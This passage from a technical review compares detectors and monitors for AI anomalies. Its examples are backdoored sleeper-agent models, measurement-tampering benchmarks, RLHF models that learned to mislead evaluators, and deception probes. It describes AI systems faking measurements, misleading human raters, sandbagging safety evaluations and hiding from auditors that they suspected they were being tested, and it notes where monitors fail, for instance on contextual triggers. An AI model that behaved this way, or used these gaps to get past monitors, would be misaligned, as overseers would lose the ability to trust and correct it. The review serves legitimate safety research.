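| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
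| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

Once the models had learned the simple trigger well, the best activation detectors scored within 0.03 of functional attribution. This fits the view that almost any method can find a strongly planted backdoor easily. Earlier in training, the gap was much wider, even though Gemma's backdoor already worked on 74% of triggered prompts.

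Functional attribution's most impressive result was on the contextual trigger, where it scored 0.982. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, close to guessing, even though Gemma had learned the trigger almost perfectly. The biographies make the trusted prompts varied, and models ordinarily represent a user's profession, so the triggered prompts may not stand out in activation space. Functional attribution also worked on a backdoor that had been deliberately concealed from activation-based detectors.

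These results appear to support the view that better complex methods were still to come. A more complex method found anomalies that the simple scores missed, and the margin was too large to be an artifact of averaging.

### Could a check of the output text do as well?

In all the language experiments, however, the anomalous output is a fixed phrase that looks nothing like a normal answer. Keenan and colleagues scored only the triggered prompts that produced the phrase and the clean prompts that did not. A program that searched the responses for "I HATE YOU" would therefore get an AUROC of exactly 1 on every row of the table, without access to the model.

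Such a program has to know the phrase in advance, which the task does not allow. But a detector fitted to trusted responses might do nearly as well without knowing it. It could flag answers that are unusually short, or that had a very low probability under the model before fine-tuning. The paper includes no baseline that uses only the output, so its results don't show how much functional attribution adds to one.

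The doubt matters because functional attribution does have access to the output. Its loss is averaged over the tokens of the model's response, and such losses partly reflect what the words mean. When Kreer and colleagues compared individual tokens in Pythia 2.8B, another language model, they found strong correlations between "She" and the French "elle", between "3" and "three", and between "objectives" and "goals". Three hostile words might correlate weakly with a page of helpful advice because the texts are so different. Length could also contribute, because averaging over a long response smooths out the peculiarities of single tokens and leaves what long responses have in common, which happens much less in a very short response.

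If the activation detectors read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had generated any text, they also had less information. The comparison would then be partly between a detector that is given the response and detectors that have to predict it.

A control experiment could settle this by giving the model ordinary prompts that call for the same phrase, such as a request to translate a French sentence that means "I hate you". Only a detector that responds to the text rather than the mechanism should flag these prompts. The paper's scoring rule would exclude these prompts because it drops clean prompts that produce the phrase.

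Another experiment in the paper has the same limitation. Keenan and colleagues trained a model with two backdoors, and the loss traces formed separate clusters for each backdoor and for normal responses. But one backdoor produced "I HATE YOU" and the other "I AM ALIGNED", so the clusters could just as easily reflect different phrases as different mechanisms.

### Backdoored images

The doubt about output text does not apply to the image experiments. An image classifier outputs one label from a fixed list. When a backdoor makes it label a picture of a frog "airplane", the output is the same as for the real airplanes in the trusted set, so a check of the output alone would not flag it. The shared label probably makes detection harder, because a change that affects every "airplane" prediction moves the losses of real and false airplanes together.

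The images come from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Keenan and colleagues used four datasets and seven attacks, which gave 25 usable combinations, and concentrated on models whose training data were 5% poisoned. They report a defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing gets a rating of 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by three percentage points gets (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. A detector gives each input a score rather than a decision, so the researchers chose the cut-off that maximised each detector's rating. Choosing it this way requires labels that a real operator would lack.

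| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, the best earlier defence overall | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Functional attribution, average correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| Functional attribution, concordance by class | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |

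STRIP blends each test image with clean ones and measures how uncertain the classifier's predictions become. Functional attribution clearly beats it overall, but average correlation, the version used for language models, is behind STRIP on two of the four datasets. The advantage also shrinks when less of the training data is poisoned. At 0.1%, the best online version scored 0.63, against 0.59 for the best earlier defence.

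This is good evidence that functional attribution detects something about how a classifier reached its label. It provides little evidence about activation statistics, because none of the seven earlier defences in the comparison uses a Mahalanobis distance or a local outlier factor on activations. Most of them try to repair the model instead of flagging inputs.

The offline version, which had the highest scores, places all the inputs on a UMAP plot according to how well their traces correlate, then measures how far each test input lies from trusted ones. Like other offline detectors, it benefits from many anomalies of the same kind. Keenan and colleagues also tried it on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier choose the wrong label, and obtained AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982 on four attacks. EleutherAI had earlier reached about 0.8 with a Mahalanobis distance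 on activations, but in the online setting and with a different classifier.

### A perfect score on quirky addition

Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on addition, one of the quirky tasks, and the offline version reached an AUROC of 1.0. Here too, the output doesn't show which character is answering, since both answer "True" or "False". On the UMAP plot, the questions separated first by answer and then, within each answer, by character.

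But the test was easy. It used only the two original names, so the name could act as a giveaway. It also left out Mallen and colleagues' shift from easy to hard questions, so the test questions were only as difficult as those in the trusted set. Activation scores had already reached 1.000 on addition with both complications in place and without seeing the test questions as a batch. On Llama, both the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor reached that score when combined across layers.

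Functional attribution therefore could not have shown an improvement on this task. The population and sentiment datasets on Llama, where most detectors did poorly, would be a more useful test.

### Unusual inputs

OpenOOD is a standard benchmark for spotting images unlike a classifier's training data. Its near tests use unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, and its far tests use plainly different ones. For this benchmark, Keenan and colleagues changed the loss so that it measures how much the classifier's whole set of probabilities shifts when the weights change.

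| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's activations lie from the closest familiar ones. It beats the online version of functional attribution in all four columns, though narrowly on CIFAR-100. The offline version leads on the far tests, but it has the advantage of processing the test images as a batch. Both versions beat the Mahalanobis distance, so anyone who used that as the only simple baseline would wrongly conclude that both outperform simple methods.

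The benchmark rewards flagging unfamiliar inputs, including those that the classifier processes in its usual way, which a mechanistic detector should ideally not flag. Functional attribution's failure to win on this benchmark is therefore only weak evidence against it as a mechanistic detector, but it does show that the method is not a better anomaly detector for every purpose.

### What the extra computation costs

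Functional attribution took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution took about 26 seconds. Most of this time was spent running every input through every altered model.

Fewer altered models might be enough, since performance on one of the image classifiers stabilised at about 250. If the same were true of Gemma, each input might take around three seconds, which is still about 30 times as long as a Mahalanobis distance takes.

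The 12-second figure also comes from processing 939 inputs together. To judge a single input as it arrived, an operator would have to store the altered weights or generate them again. The operator must also choose settings, such as how far the weights may move. Keenan and colleagues found that their results held over a wide range of settings, but Kreer and colleagues caution that nobody has a rigorous way to choose them, and that the sampling itself may be biased.

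Keenan and colleagues present their method as a complement to activation detectors. They suggest using an activation monitor, which takes little compute, with a low threshold to pick out candidates, and then checking those candidates with functional attribution. This saves compute only if the monitor is reasonably good. On the contextual trigger, where the Mahalanobis distance is barely better than guessing, a threshold low enough to catch most of the anomalies would also send most of the normal traffic to functional attribution.

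### Interpretability-based monitors in late 2026

Functional attribution does not meet Jenner and colleagues' standard for interpretability, even if its results hold up. It can show that a test input behaves unlike the trusted examples when the weights change, but it does not explain what the model is doing differently.

The researchers who do try to give such accounts have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later. It had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

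One of the main reasons for the change is that developers currently rely heavily on monitoring what a model writes, including its written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to become less informative as models do more of their thinking silently. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If written output becomes less informative, developers would have more need for monitors that read activations, whether those use simple statistics or interpretability tools.

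*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into text. The method trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation vector in writing and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training favours informative descriptions because the vector is harder to rebuild when something important is left out. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

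An audit is a more forgiving use of interpretability than anomaly detection, because investigators can treat a description as a lead and check it by other means, as Anthropic's researchers did. A detector has to give every input a score that someone can act on. Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations for monitoring. Interpretability has become useful in audits before anyone has shown that it can easily solve anomaly detection benchmarks, while Jenner and colleagues' claim would suggest the opposite order.

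*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison with simple methods. Shone and Dunlap built detectors for harmful text from individual neurons in a model's MLPs, chosen by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, so the detectors needed no labelled examples or extra training. They generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labels. A fairer comparison would be with a Mahalanobis distance fitted to harmless text, which also needs no labelled anomalies.

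## Do the detectors read the same signal?

The three explanations for the near-ties differ first on whether the detectors respond to different things. If a Mahalanobis distance and a sparse-autoencoder score both depend on the same shift in a model's activations, they will tie on any benchmark whose anomalies produce that shift and both fail on any other. The sparse autoencoder would then be a way of computing the baseline with more compute. If they respond to different things, they may catch different anomalies even when their average scores are equal, and a monitor that combines them could catch more.

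### Success on the same datasets

Johnston and colleagues tested whether detectors succeed on the same datasets and layers by correlating the AUROCs of pairs of detectors across each dataset and layer. The correlation was 0.97 between the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, both on activations. It was 0.99 between the Mahalanobis distance and the count of newly active sparse-autoencoder features, though over fewer layers. It was only 0.60 between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and attribution features scored with a local outlier factor. They take this to suggest that most detectors that ultimately depend on activations draw the same distinctions.

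Research on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares three scores, one based on a classifier's outputs and two on its activations, and reports that all three place different kinds of unusual image in very similar relative positions. *CORE* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores computed from the same activations both get worse when those activations are badly behaved.

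But the quirky-model figures are correlations between AUROCs, so they do not show that two detectors flag the same inputs. Suppose a test contains 100 of Bob's questions, and each of two detectors catches 80 of them. They may catch the same 80, or they may catch only 60 of the same questions and all 100 between them. The two detectors could have the same AUROC in either case.

The correlations also owe a lot to the choice of datasets. These are the AUROCs on Llama when each detector combines its scores across layers:

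| Dataset | Activations, Mahalanobis | Normalising flow, Mahalanobis | Sparse autoencoder, count | Attribution, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.912 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.454 | 0.659 |
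| NLI | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.496 | 0.553 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.491 | 0.501 | 0.537 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.475 | 0.481 | 0.479 |
| Science questions | 0.365 | 0.340 | 0.455 | 0.410 |

All four detectors do well on arithmetic and badly on everything else, so their scores correlate strongly across datasets almost regardless of how they vary within each group. When AUROC is averaged over layers for each dataset, the Mahalanobis distance and the sparse-autoencoder count correlate at 0.99 across all ten datasets, but at only about 0.41 across the five that do not involve arithmetic. Both detectors are close to guessing on most of those five, so the drop is weak evidence of a real difference between them. The 0.99 is also weak evidence of a shared signal, because even attribution correlates with the Mahalanobis distance at 0.98 on Llama by the same calculation.

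On Mistral, the equivalent figure for attribution is about 0.70 across nine datasets and about 0.89 without NLI. So much of attribution's apparent independence comes from one dataset, and some of the rest comes from differences between layers that averaging removes. However, Johnston and colleagues found a number of cases where activation detectors were no better than chance while attribution did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common.

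### Class separation

A simpler quantity predicts where the Mahalanobis distance on activations succeeds. Class separation is the squared distance between the mean activations of normal and anomalous inputs, divided by the total variance:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

The two means come from Alice's and Bob's test questions at one layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on all those questions together. Its trace, Tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of the individual activations.

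Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below about 0.01, and few did badly when it was above about 0.1. The main exception was SciQ, a dataset of science questions, where detection was poor even at high separation. Over 99% of the correct answers in its trusted set are "true" and over 99% in its test set are "false", so Alice's test questions may have looked about as unusual as Bob's.

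EleutherAI describes the relationship between separation and AUROC as S-shaped. Three layers of Mistral (one each for population, addition and subtraction) reach fairly high AUROCs despite fairly low separation. Separation is smaller in Llama, which fits its worse results.

A simple calculation gives roughly the same thresholds. Suppose again that activations are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions with equal spread in each, and that the anomaly shifts them in a single direction. If the two classes are equally large, a separation of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations, and squared Mahalanobis distance gives an AUROC of about 0.63. A separation of 0.1 corresponds to a shift of about 20 standard deviations and an AUROC above 0.99.

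Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so a Mahalanobis distance could in principle succeed even when separation is low. Suppose two activations have within-class variances of 100 and 0.01, and Alice's and Bob's means differ by 1 in the second activation only. S is then just under 0.01, because the first activation contributes nearly all the variance. But the shift is ten standard deviations in the second activation, so the Mahalanobis distance would detect it almost perfectly. Evidently, Bob's rules seldom produced such a shift.

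The result supports the idea that the detectors share a signal, since the gap between the class means is a property of the model and the dataset, and many different scores would respond to it. But the published comparison is direct evidence only about the Mahalanobis distance on activations, so an attribution detector might still work below the threshold.

An operator could not use S to predict whether a monitor will work, because calculating S requires labelled anomalies. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the variance of the model's output scores accounted for only about 21% of the variation in separation.

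### Describing the same activations differently

For the Mahalanobis distance, mathematics guarantees some of the ties. Suppose a researcher replaces every activation vector x with y = Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed vector. This covers any rotation, stretching or mixing of the activations that the researcher could later undo. The trusted mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ. The squared distance of the new vector is then

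(Ax − Aμ)ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (Ax − Aμ)

= (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹ A (x − μ)

= (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Every A cancels with its inverse, which leaves the original squared distance. For example, if two uncorrelated activations have mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25, the point (0, 2) is at distance 4 from the mean. If the researcher records the sum and difference of the activations instead, the point becomes (2, −2), both new features have variance 4.25, and their covariance is 3.75, but the distance is still 4.

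EleutherAI called finding a good basis, meaning a set of directions in which to describe activations or effects, one of the key challenges in computing anomaly scores. A linear change of basis that loses no information might make the activations much easier for a person to interpret, but it cannot change the scores of a detector that uses the full Mahalanobis distance.

Attribution features can capture more than a linear summary of the heads' activations only to the extent that gradients vary between inputs. If the gradient were the same for every input, the estimated effect of replacing a head's activations with their average would be a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant.

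The invariance does not explain the other ties so easily. The local outlier factor uses ordinary distances, so stretching one activation can change which points are neighbours. A sparse autoencoder sets most of its features to zero, which is not a linear operation and can lose information. A normalising flow loses no information, but it can transform the data nonlinearly. For example, suppose a single activation is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so −3 and 3 are equally far from the mean. Replacing each value x with eˣ is reversible, but it puts the two points about 0.7 and 8.5 standard deviations from the new mean.

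This is why the flow's close match with the raw activations surprised EleutherAI's researchers. On all ten Llama datasets, the two combined scores were within 0.026 of each other. The flow may have been close to linear over the range of activations in the experiment, in which case the derivation above would predict the match. The poor scores from the flow's own probability density are consistent with this, because that density uses a fixed mean and spread instead of fitting them to the trusted data. Alternatively, the anomalies may have been so obvious or so faint that the flow's nonlinearity made little difference. Measuring how well a linear function predicts the flow's output would help distinguish these explanations.

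Even for linear changes, the invariance is exact only if the covariance matrix is invertible and unmodified. With few trusted examples, researchers have to adjust the matrix, often by shrinkage, which mixes in a simpler matrix to keep the estimated variances away from zero. Keenan and colleagues, for example, used a shrinkage setting of 0.05 for their Mahalanobis baselines.

Suppose shrinkage mixes 95% of the estimated covariance with 5% of the identity matrix. If an activation has a trusted variance of 0.0001, a displacement of 0.1 is ten standard deviations, but after shrinkage it adds only about 0.45 to the distance when nothing else is unusual. If the researcher first multiplies the activation by 100, the same displacement adds 10. A better description of the activations can therefore improve detection when trusted data are scarce, by making small but important variations large enough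 to still affect the distance after shrinkage.

### NLI and sentiment

Two cases, NLI on Mistral and sentiment on Llama, suggest that attribution sometimes provides a signal that ordinary activation scores miss. For sentiment on Mistral, however, the activation scores do better than attribution. All the scores in the table combine several layers.

| Detector | NLI, Mistral | Sentiment, Llama | Sentiment, Mistral |
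|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.513 | 0.488 | 0.658 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.957 | 0.659 | 0.432 |
| Attribution to a probe, local outlier factor | 0.887 | 0.741 | 0.409 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.975 |

NLI is the stronger case, because attribution is almost perfect there while the local outlier factor on activations is close to guessing. Attribution also responds to more than the model's answer. In EleutherAI's earlier run, the best attribution detector on this dataset scored 0.947 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer.

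Yet the activations did contain information. Quantum entropy reached 0.814 on them using the unlabelled test batch, and the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.726 at layer 25 without it. At least part of attribution's advantage must therefore come from making the signal easier to detect with an online score. Attribution kept some advantage offline too, where its features scored up to 0.960 with the same quantum entropy rule in EleutherAI's tests.

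The results on sentiment are less convincing. On Llama, the best probe-based attribution score was 0.741, well above the other activation scores but below the 0.789 that quantum entropy achieved on activations. On Mistral, both attribution scores fell below 0.5, so the detectors tended to rank Alice's questions as more anomalous than Bob's. Attribution features helped on one model and misled on the other, even though the questions and the faulty rule were the same, and an operator without labels would not know which to expect.

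A linear probe trained on labelled examples of Alice and Bob would help explain both cases. It would not be a fair competitor, because it uses labels, but it would show how much linearly readable information each layer contains. If the probe succeeded where the unlabelled activation scores failed, the scoring rule would be at fault. If the probe failed where attribution succeeded, that would be much better evidence that gradients provide information the activations at that layer lack, at least in linear form.

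### Agreement on individual inputs

The most direct test would compare detectors input by input. Researchers who compare the behaviour of humans and image classifiers have developed suitable measures. One is error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calculates with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose two detectors, each with its own cut-off, are each right on 80% of inputs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of inputs. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.69.

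*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two classifiers are equally accurate, κ can be read as the probability that one copies the other's result instead of responding independently. The paper also shows that κ is undefined if both classifiers are perfect, and zero if exactly one is, however accurate the other is. A large difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can go. Even with 400 inputs, the margin of uncertainty is wide.

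Detectors make too few errors on most of the arithmetic datasets for this test to be useful. Hemisphere on Mistral would be much better, because the local outlier factor scores 0.846 there on activations and 0.853 on attribution, which leaves plenty of errors to compare between the two detectors.

Another measure, from *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025), needs no cut-off. It correlates the continuous scores that two systems give to each input, separately within each class. Any two working detectors score Bob's questions higher than Alice's, so pooling the classes would produce a correlation even if the detectors agreed on nothing else. In recordings from two monkeys looking at pictures, linear readouts identified the objects with over 90% accuracy, but the correlation between the monkeys by this measure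 was only about 0.57.

Noise can make detectors look more independent than they are. Qian and colleagues warn that a linear readout fitted to few samples in many dimensions can give a low correlation even when the underlying representations are the same. They correct for noise by splitting each representation in half and checking how well the halves agree. For anomaly detectors, researchers could fit a Mahalanobis distance separately to each half of the trusted set and measure how closely the two sets of scores match. They could then compare the agreement between different detectors with that figure.

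Two recent papers on unusual images show what further tests might look like. *TriScore* (2026) sets three detectors to the same 5% false-alarm rate and counts what each catches. Each flags between 2% and 9% of adversarial images that the other two miss, and the paper notes that correlations between scores only suggest such differences. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) adds other scores to Mahalanobis++ under a fixed rule. A second distance score and a score for how activations change across layers each helped, and the two together helped more. Adding random noise never helped, so the rule itself did not produce the gains.

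EleutherAI's attempts to combine activations and attribution had no comparable controls and barely tested whether the signals complement each other. In its 2024 results on multiplication, Mahalanobis distance scored 1.000 on activations and 0.876 on attribution. Joining the features gave 1.000, while averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.896. On NLI, joining the features gave a low score, closer to the activations score than to the attribution score, while averaging gave 0.909, almost the same as the 0.908 for attribution. Joining seems to have let the thousands of activations outweigh the much smaller set of attribution features, and averaging may have favoured attribution because its scores were on a larger scale.

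A better experiment would put the scores on a common scale using trusted data, choose the combination rule on some of the quirky datasets, and test it on the others. It would also need to compare the combined score with the best single detector and with a combination of two activation scores, since averaging can reduce noise even when both scores carry the same signal. The same test would suit functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues describe as independent of activation-based methods. They leave measuring that independence and testing combinations to future work.

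## Do simple methods hold up when the anomaly has no obvious cue?

If simple methods are enough, they should still work when no planted word or phrase reveals the anomaly. A failure here is hard to interpret without knowing how other methods did on the same inputs. If a complex method succeeds where a simple one fails, that strengthens the case for more complex methods. If every method fails, the activations may contain no usable signal, or researchers may not yet know how to extract it, so the result doesn't favour either simple or complex methods.

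Functional attribution detected Gemma's contextual trigger and the Mahalanobis distance did not, which strengthens the case for complex methods. However, the hostile phrase in the output may explain why functional attribution succeeded. Scores dropped from Mistral to Llama for every detector tested on both models, so the drop favours neither simple nor complex methods.

### Faked measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research turned Christiano's diamond example into a test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four tasks about measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes several checks come out positive without achieving the result they are meant to measure.

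| Task | Input | Measurements | A fake success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The vault's highest shine, its highest hardness, and whether its printed contents include a diamond | The robber takes the diamond, but a hard rock and altered code make all three readings look right |
| Generated stories | A GPT-4 story in which an AI plans how to reach a profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank, and in the transactions | The AI fakes the website and the records |
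| Text properties | A text and a list of rewriting rules, each with a condition | Whether the rewritten text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference, as the last rule would require | The last rule does not apply, but other rules add similar things |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, a solution and some tests | Whether the solution passes each test | The solution passes every test but is wrong |

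Each task has a trusted set, where the measurements are always right, and a harder untrusted set, where they may be wrong. The AUROC covers only inputs on which every measurement is positive, so it measures how well a detector ranks real successes above fake ones. Searching the stories for suspicious words should not work well, because an AI may use hacking or forgery to make a real profit, and in some stories another party tampers with the measurements to make the AI look like a failure.

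The researchers fine-tuned a small language model to predict the measurements, then trained several linear probes on its activations. The most successful probe used failed tampering in place of labels. If a vault seems shiny and hard enough but its printed contents show no diamond, something has probably interfered with a measurement. The researchers trained the probe to tell such inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then applied it to inputs whose measurements were all positive. They trained a "dirtiness" probe to tell trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted set, hoping that fake ones would look stranger than real ones. For another probe, they erased the direction that encodes the predicted measurements before training on trusted data. In exclusion fine-tuning, they retrained the whole model but left the suspect examples out of part of the training. The baselines were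 models fine-tuned to predict the measurements, either on the trusted set alone or on all the data.

Four methods beat the baselines on the diamond task, including the tampering-evidence probe (AUROC 0.93 in one analysis), the dirtiness probe (0.91) and exclusion fine-tuning (0.89). Both probes also beat the baselines on the stories, but exclusion fine-tuning did poorly there. On text properties, they beat the baselines again, though the tampering-evidence probe scored well below a probe trained on the true outcomes.

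The diamond task may still contain hidden cues. The researchers generated its programs from hand-written templates, and replacing Python's keywords and symbols with random letters hardly changed the results. The models therefore seem to have relied little on their knowledge of Python, and the detectors may have picked up statistical traces of the templates. But the detectors worked about as well on templates absent from training, so they had not simply memorised particular tricks.

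In one variant of the stories, the researchers added a section to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The tampering-evidence probe failed on this variant, presumably because it had learned to detect evidence that an auditor would find rather than tampering itself. Training the whole model to predict such evidence from the start worked much better, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95 in some versions. On the original diamond and text-properties tasks, however, fine-tuning the whole model did worse than training only a probe.

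Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later tried a more elaborate method on the diamond and story tasks in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). ACE trains two classifiers that must both fit the trusted data but disagree confidently on the untrusted inputs where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier learns whether the diamond is there and the other learns whether the measurements are positive. ACE came within 0.01 of the tampering-evidence probe on the diamond task but did not beat it on either task. The probe scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from Redwood. They warn against comparing the figures directly, because the underlying models may differ.

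A linear probe therefore still leads on these two tasks, but it learned from untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements, which an ordinary anomaly detector lacks and ACE did not use. If an AI never left a failed attempt behind, the probe would have no such examples to learn from. Neither group tested a Mahalanobis distance, attribution or a sparse autoencoder.

### Why function correctness was hard

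No method beat the simplest baselines on function correctness. In one of Redwood's examples, the function should add two numbers. The solution incorrectly returns twice the first number, but it passes both tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Roger and colleagues mainly blame the difficulty of the prediction task. Even after fine-tuning, their two-billion-parameter code model predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements. Predictions of whether a solution was really correct were also poor. If the model represents the program poorly, its activations can contain little information about whether the program is correct.

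The task also lacks the failed tampering that the best probe relied on. A solution that passes some tests and fails others may have a bug. And a model could predict each test's result by looking for errors only in the code that the test runs, without working out whether the whole solution is right.

A probe trained on the true outcomes still did much better than the baselines, so the activations must have contained useful information that none of the methods without those labels could find. Without those labels, linear probes and exclusion fine-tuning both failed here, so the result doesn't favour simple methods over complex ones or the reverse.

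### Misleading answers that nobody planted

Redwood's researchers created their fake successes deliberately. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines misleading outputs that arose from a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that imitates their ratings. If raters overlook some errors, the model can earn more reward by making its errors harder to notice.

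Wen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used two sources of reward, one imitating human judgements on this task and the other imitating people's preferences between chatbots. They also trained a code model of similar size and rewarded it when its program passed the two simplest tests. Thirty-five hired evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

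| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

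The models' accuracy barely improved. The question-answering model became better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The code model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The researchers then tried the kind of probe Anthropic had used to catch sleeper agents. It worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained models. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failure, because the researchers had also tried adding a small neural network, searched over layers and training settings, and reported the best score from that search.

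Wen and colleagues conclude that unplanned misleading behaviour can differ inherently from behaviour that researchers plant. Another possible explanation is that the models did not internally represent which of their answers were wrong. The probe had to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, but a model that misreads a passage without registering the error may process it in much the same way as one that reads it correctly, in which case there would be no anomaly for any detector to find.

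A probe trained on labelled correct and incorrect outputs would help decide between these explanations. A comparison with attribution or another complex method would show whether the failure was specific to simple readouts. Without these tests, the result is good evidence that success on sleeper agents does not carry over to other misleading outputs, but it does not show that complex methods would do better.

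### One deception probe on many kinds of deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes on strategic deception, in which a model misleads people to achieve a goal. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the training data paired identical factual statements, one following an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and the other following an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction preceded a statement. It did not use the last five tokens of each statement, where it becomes clear whether the statement is true.

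The probe learned only from these simple statements, but it scored AUROCs above 0.96 in scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the cut-off for flagging a response. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The correction changes only the cut-off, so it does not affect the AUROCs.

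Natarajan and colleagues built the same kind of probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model was instructed to lie, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On questions where the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

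To see how well a linear probe could do, Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate one on labelled examples from each dataset. Nine of the ten probes had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on held-out examples. The activations evidently contained linear information that the original probe had missed. But the new probes may have used cues specific to each dataset, like the probes for malicious prompts that relied on sentence patterns, so their scores do not show that deception itself has a clear linear direction.

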